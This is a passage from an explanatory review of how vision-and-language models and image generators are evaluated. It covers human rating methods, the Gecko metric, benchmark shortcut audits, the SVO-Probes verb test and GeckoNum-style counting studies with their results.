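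| SD1.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On the existing prompts, rating word by word beat the five-point scale for three of the four generators and scored only 0.01 lower for the fourth, SDXL. The yes-or-no questions beat the scale for two generators and did worse for the other two, so her claim was too general for the table she showed. The results on the designed prompts support it much better, since both methods beat the scale for all four generators. Choosing between two pictures gave lower agreement, below 0.5 in half of the comparisons.

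Raters can agree closely and still produce wrong scores if they all correctly answer the same bad question. One prompt specified that there should be no cars, but the yes-or-no questions asked whether there were cars. All four pictures lost marks, although the raters who checked the prompt word by word gave them full marks.

The choice of method also affected the rankings. On the existing prompts, Imagen had the lowest average on the five-point scale, but SD1.5 had the lowest on the yes-or-no questions. Wiles and colleagues therefore tested whether each difference was larger than chance would explain. They also repeated the comparison on prompts that raters could judge consistently. Within this group, all the methods gave the same ranking on the designed prompts, but on the existing prompts the yes-or-no questions often gave different results from the other two ways of scoring single pictures.

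### Replacing the raters with a model

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, the researchers also built an automatic measure, which they called Gecko. It works in five steps:

1. A language model marks the parts of the prompt that a picture can show. In "A red colored dog", these are "red colored" and "dog".
2. It writes a question and the expected answer for each part.
3. Another model removes questions that do not follow from the prompt.
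4. A vision-and-language model answers the remaining questions about the picture.
5. The program averages the results into one score.

Older measures of this kind gave a question 1 point if the model's preferred answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Gecko divides the score of the correct answer by the total score of all possible answers, so a correct answer counts for less when the model is uncertain. If "yes" is correct and the model gives it 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the question gets 0.6 points instead of 1.

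Gecko's scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.59 with the human ratings when Gemini Flash answered the questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the pictures in the same order. CLIP, an older model that measures how similar a picture and a text are, reached 0.13 to 0.26. A version of Gecko with weaker models still found every significant difference between the four generators, so it was more reliable for ranking generators than for judging a single picture. According to Nematzadeh's slides, question-based measures have trouble with text in pictures, artistic style and named entities.

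Splitting the prompt into questions may matter less for accuracy than she suggested. A rival measure, VQAScore, asks a model one question about the whole prompt and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. With the same Gemini Flash model, it came within 0.07 of Gecko on every comparison with ratings of single pictures. In *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026) got better results with the single question for four of the five models they tried. Separate questions are still useful for showing which part of the prompt the picture doesn't match.

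Nematzadeh's statement that models can replace raters if they are reliable enough has become easier to defend. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 23 models and five human experts answered questions about AI-generated images. Gemini 3 Pro beat the best expert by about eight points, but most models got only around 60% right. The experiment shows that a model can replace an individual rater, but the answer key still came from a larger team of people who had checked one another's work.

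### Do the faults persist, and do they matter?

Recent audits have found many picture questions that models can answer without the picture. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks. Five models that saw only the text averaged 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams. The researchers removed 41% of the items because the models answered them correctly too often without the image. They later removed another 1,569 because of wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions or unreliable scoring.

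In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models questions from six benchmarks without the images or any mention that they were missing. The models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This figure includes lucky guesses. A model that normally scores 75% would keep a third of that by guessing among four options. But guessing can't explain another of their results. They trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Using only what it had learned from the dataset's text, it outscored the leading models on new questions from the same benchmark and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

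*Seeing without Looking* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports that two models lost only about 3% on a test of whether an object is in a picture when the researchers deleted three quarters of the image data, but the remaining quarter may be enough to recognise a dog. Researchers can also write questions that depend more on the image. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4%.

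Defenders of broad benchmarks can reply that the scores still track real progress. When Yuan and colleagues removed more than two thirds of the items, the average score fell by 20.3%, but the ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Some of this agreement was inevitable because the remaining items came from the original set. Chen and colleagues provide more independent support. They had a model write 20 new prompts and nearly reproduced the rankings of eight image generators on three established benchmarks.

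The commonsense study also contains evidence for this reply. Seeing the question raised Gopher's score more than the smallest model's on all four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, for instance, the smallest model gained 2.2 points and Gopher gained 22.1. The larger models were better at using both the cues and the question.

Rankings are less dependable when the scoring method changes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) had models answer in their own words and used another model to compare their answers with a reference. Several models ranked significantly differently than they had on multiple choice. Even a correct ranking is little evidence of how good the best model is. The top-scoring model on the chest X-ray benchmark could not read X-rays, which a hospital choosing software for that task would need to know.

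## What do controlled tests of verbs and numbers reveal?

Two of the tests Nematzadeh helped build, SVO-Probes and GeckoNum, change one thing at a time. SVO-Probes, named after the subject, verb and object of a sentence, tests models on verbs, and GeckoNum is a set of number prompts for image generators. Models that did well on general benchmarks did badly on both. Newer models have overcome some of these weaknesses, and other researchers have disputed what the verb test measures.

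### How SVO-Probes works

Hendricks and Nematzadeh took their vocabulary from Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned web images that developers often used for pretraining, so a model could not fail just because a word was new to it. They reduced captions to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "girl, lie, grass", and paired each with others that differed in only one of the three, such as "girl, sit, grass" or "puppy, lie, grass". Then they searched the web for photographs of each combination and paid people to check the photographs, write simple sentences for them, and confirm that each sentence did not also fit the non-matching picture. The resulting dataset covers 421 verbs and contains more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs.

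The model judges one pair at a time. The table shows the zero-shot accuracy (in percent) of the main model, a close copy of ViLBERT.

| What differs in the non-matching image | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94.4 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| Verb | 93.8 | 27.8 | 60.8 |
| Object | 94.4 | 52.4 | 73.4 |
| All pairs | 93.8 | 34.8 | 64.3 |

The overall score gives both kinds of pair equal weight, so it is (93.8 + 34.8) / 2 = 64.3%. A model that accepted every pair would score 50%, the same as guessing. The main model came fairly close to accepting every pair, and when only the verb was wrong, it accepted the picture 72% of the time.

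Verbs were the hardest part for all seven versions of the model the researchers tried. They were also hardest in combinations common in the training data, so rare words do not explain the difficulty. Subjects may have been harder than objects partly because the swapped subjects were more alike, as with "child" and "adult".

The models also ranked differently on SVO-Probes than on an ordinary image-retrieval test. In the retrieval test, the main model ranked the right photograph first for 41.9% of sentences, and one variant did so for 33.6%. On SVO-Probes, the variant scored 68.1% and the main model 64.3%. The variant rejected far more of the wrong pictures (56.0% against 34.8%), though it also rejected more of the right ones. A simple baseline that multiplied image features by text features also scored higher than the main model, at 66.3%. A developer who chose a model by its retrieval score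 could have picked one that was worse at detecting a wrong verb.

Hendricks and Nematzadeh suspected that the training data had biased the models toward judging that a sentence matches a picture. Web captions often mention things that are not in the picture, so a model may learn to accept loosely related sentences as matches. They trained the same model on MSCOCO, a smaller dataset with captions written by hand for each picture. Its overall score rose to 68.0%, and its accuracy on non-matching pairs rose from 34.8% to 60.9%.

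### Do the models know more verbs than the test shows?

In *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024) argued that matching images with captions is a poor way to test whether models understand verbs. During pretraining, developers usually pick the non-matching captions at random, so models learn to reject unrelated captions but get little practice at spotting a single wrong word. The researchers instead hid the verb, as in "A person ... on a trail", and had ViLBERT and three similar models fill it in. The right verb was among each model's top five predictions about 74% of the time. They concluded that these models understand verbs better than earlier work had suggested.

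Their own control experiment weakens that conclusion. When they hid the whole image as well, the models still found the verb about 61% of the time, so seeing the image improved accuracy by only about 13 percentage points. BERT, a language model without the extra training on captions and images, found the verb 36.1% of the time. Much of the models' accuracy therefore came from the text, and familiarity with how people write captions probably helped too.

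Counting the top five guesses is also lenient, because a model that lists both "sitting" and "lying" for "A girl ... on grass" gets credit whichever one the picture shows. In SVO-Probes, the model must tell the two apart.

Beňová and colleagues also repeated the matching test and reported that ViLBERT scored 46.3%, "below random guessing", on a test set in which two thirds of the pairs do not match. ViLBERT got 95.4% of the 11,571 matching pairs right and 20.9% of the 22,322 non-matching ones. Weighting the two kinds equally, as the original study did, gives a score of about 58%, close to the 60.8% that Hendricks and Nematzadeh reported for verbs.

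The same weighting explains why ViLBERT's score rose to 65.2% when Beňová and colleagues hid the image, a result they found striking and took as a sign that the matching test needs improvement. Without the image, the model rejected almost every pair, and rejection was the right answer two thirds of the time. With equal weighting, it scores 51.5%, about what one would expect without the image.

The researchers found better evidence against matching by examining which words affected a model's decision. LXMERT, another of the four models, correctly rejected "The person ran on the trail" for a picture of someone walking. But the most influential words were "person" and "trail", not "ran". A model can get a verb question right without using the verb, even in a controlled test.

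### Does more training data help?

Two years after SVO-Probes, Hendricks and Nematzadeh were senior authors on *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding* (Bugliarello, Sartran and colleagues, 2023). The study tested newer models on SVO-Probes and three other tests of fine detail, which cover skills such as counting, spatial relations and telling apart two captions that use the same words in a different order. It used an easier scoring rule for SVO-Probes. The original test counts any match score above 0.5 as a yes, so a model that gives the right picture 0.91 and the wrong one 0.90 fails on the wrong one. Under the new rule, the model only has to score the right picture higher.

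Most models now scored between 81.6% and 90.0%, with chance still at 50%. The 2021 scores therefore no longer reflect what vision-and-language models can do, although some of the improvement probably comes from the easier rule.

How the models learned mattered more than how much data they had. ALBEF gained one point on average across the tests when it was trained on 14 million images instead of 4 million. A related model, X-VLM, also learned to connect words and phrases with particular regions of a picture. Trained on 4 million images, it beat the ALBEF trained on the same number by 5.2 points on average, and it beat every version of BLIP trained on 129 million. X-VLM also had people's descriptions of those regions to learn from, but when Bugliarello and colleagues gave another model the extra descriptions without X-VLM's training method, it hardly improved.

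Some abilities got worse during training. Counting improved briefly and then declined, while ordinary image retrieval kept improving. A developer watching only the retrieval score would have missed the decline. These models were small by current standards, so the study does not rule out that much larger training sets would help.

It also raises doubts about whether tests with similar names measure the same thing. Scores on the verb part of SVO-Probes had a correlation of 0.55 with scores on another test of actions. But scores on the subject part had a slightly negative correlation with scores on a test in which the participants in an action trade places.

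*DisCoCLIP* (2025) reports that BLIP scored 91.56% on SVO-Probes but still did poorly with that kind of swap, such as telling "A woman holds a puppy" from "A puppy holds a woman". Bugliarello and colleagues had reported only about 50% for BLIP on SVO-Probes. A gap that large suggests that the two teams calculated BLIP's match scores differently.

Smaller models still do worst on verbs. Behjati and Henderson (2025), in *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions*, report that the GroupViT model correctly answered 91.7% of questions about objects, 81.6% about subjects and 77.3% about verbs. The order of difficulty was the same in 2021. None of these scores comes from a leading commercial model of 2026, so they don't show how well those models understand verbs.

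### How GeckoNum tests numbers

Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, with Nematzadeh as last-named author, gave the 1,386 prompts to twelve image generators and collected 479,570 human annotations of the pictures. Five people judged each picture without seeing the prompt, so the requested number could not influence their count. The researchers based the three tasks partly on studies of how children learn about number:

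- **Exact numbers.** The prompts ask for one to ten objects, such as "7 kangaroos". Children have to learn that "two" means the same quantity whether they are counting apples or letters, so the researchers varied the objects and the wording.
- **Approximate numbers and zero.** The prompts use expressions such as "many", "fewer than" and "no". Zero is a difficult milestone for children.
- **Parts and fractions.** One prompt asks for two forks, one of them broken into two pieces. It comes from an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds counted each piece as a separate fork.

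DALL·E 3, OpenAI's generator at the time, had the highest scores on the first two tasks.

| Task | DALL·E 3 | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 45.2% | 10% |
| Approximate numbers and zero | 48.7% | 24.6% |
| Parts and fractions | 48.8% | 50% |

DALL·E 3 was 35 points above chance on exact numbers but slightly below chance on parts and fractions, although the three scores look similar. The result for parts and fractions is hard to interpret because raters answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, and some prompts produced only two relevant questions. If one was "Are there apples?", any picture of apples got half marks, even if it showed the wrong fraction. Kajić and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Because of it, the 48.8% score does not mean that DALL·E 3 was guessing.

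The exact-number results are clearer. On the simplest prompts, DALL·E 3's accuracy was 50 points lower for four objects than for one. Ten of the twelve generators did significantly better when small numbers were written as words rather than digits, and nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones. A generator with a general idea of "three" should not have depended on how the number was written or how common the noun was. On the approximate prompts about a single kind of object, every generator did worst on zero. Even DALL·E 3 consistently failed to draw a watermelon with no seeds.

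### What newer image generators can count

Google used GeckoNum within months to test its next image generator, Imagen 3. The model got 58.6% of the exact-number prompts right, 12 points more than DALL·E 3, according to Google's technical report, *Imagen 3* (2024). Google still listed numbers as difficult for all the generators it tested, along with actions such as "a person throws a football".

In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GeckoNum's simplest prompts to GPT-4o. It produced the right number of objects every time when asked for one, two or three, and 92.5% of the time when asked for four. GeckoNum's finding that even the best generators struggle with very small numbers is therefore out of date. However, GPT-4o was right only 71.3% of the time for five objects and 12.5% for ten.

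The same researchers tested whether more training would solve the problem. They fine-tuned three open generators on up to 500,000 artificial pictures with known counts, but every version drew the exact number in less than 23% of cases. They concluded that the fault lies in the design of such models. That goes further than their evidence, since they only fine-tuned existing models and trained none from scratch. Changing the random noise from which the generator starts, so that it already contained a suitable layout, helped much more. It raised accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3% on their artificial test.

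*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple mathematical reason why layout might matter. Suppose a picture has M places for objects and the generator puts each of n objects in a random place. Two objects in the same place merge into one, so the picture loses about n(n − 1)/2M objects on average. With 100 places, a request for ten loses about 0.4 objects and a request for thirty loses about 4, so tripling the number of objects increases the loss about ninefold. Among the prompts that specified an arrangement, those asking for a grid gave the most accurate counts, as the theory predicts. But the theory cannot explain why the generators in GeckoNum often drew too many objects.

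Above ten, a wrong count can still show some grasp of number. A generator that draws 22 cups when asked for 25 has followed the request better than one that always draws six, but exact scoring marks both wrong. To distinguish the two cases, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, kept the starting noise the same and changed only the number in the prompt. They then checked how often the larger number produced more objects, leaving out ties. A result of 50% means the number had no consistent effect. For comparison, they simulated a rough estimator that follows the number but is rarely exact.

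| Image generator | Larger number gave more objects, requests of 2–8 | Larger number gave more objects, requests of 12–25 | Exact count, requests of 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| SD3.5-M | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| Simulated rough estimator | 85–92% | 72–80% | 5–7% |

SD3.5-M and the rough estimator score nearly the same on exact counts, but only the estimator reliably draws more objects when asked for more. GeckoNum's exact scoring works well enough for one to ten objects but would be a poor choice for larger numbers. Layout also helped SD3.5-M, which drew the right number in 59% of pictures when Yue and Vance put a faint grid of the objects into the starting noise, compared with 4% from the prompt alone.

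Those five generators are open models, but leading commercial systems also fail on difficult requests. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote 801 hard prompts because recent models already score about 90% on GenEval, an older test that includes counting up to four. One group of prompts specifies large numbers of objects, exact ratios, angles or instrument readings. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 17.1% of the prompts in this group, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 passed 13.2%, and GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing code, passed 40.8%. Because the prompts are deliberately hard, these figures do not measure how often a generator miscounts in ordinary use.

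### Counting what is already in a picture

Vision-and-language models have the opposite task of counting the objects in a given picture. Kajić and colleagues tested this with the pictures from GeckoNum. PaliGemma, an open Google model, counted correctly 68.4% of the time, and 73.3% after fine-tuning on another counting dataset.

How accurately current models count depends heavily on the material. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a test modelled on children's development, Gemini 3.1 Pro counted at least 96% of the dot pictures correctly in every condition reported for it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58% to 80% on the same task, but on FSC-147, whose photographs often contain dozens of objects, it scored no more than 25%.

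Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse at counting objects in videos. According to *CountVideoBench* (2026), it gave the exact number for 26.9% of 104 clips, which tied for the best score among the models. People who saw the same ten frames from each clip were right 90.8% of the time, though they had no time limit.
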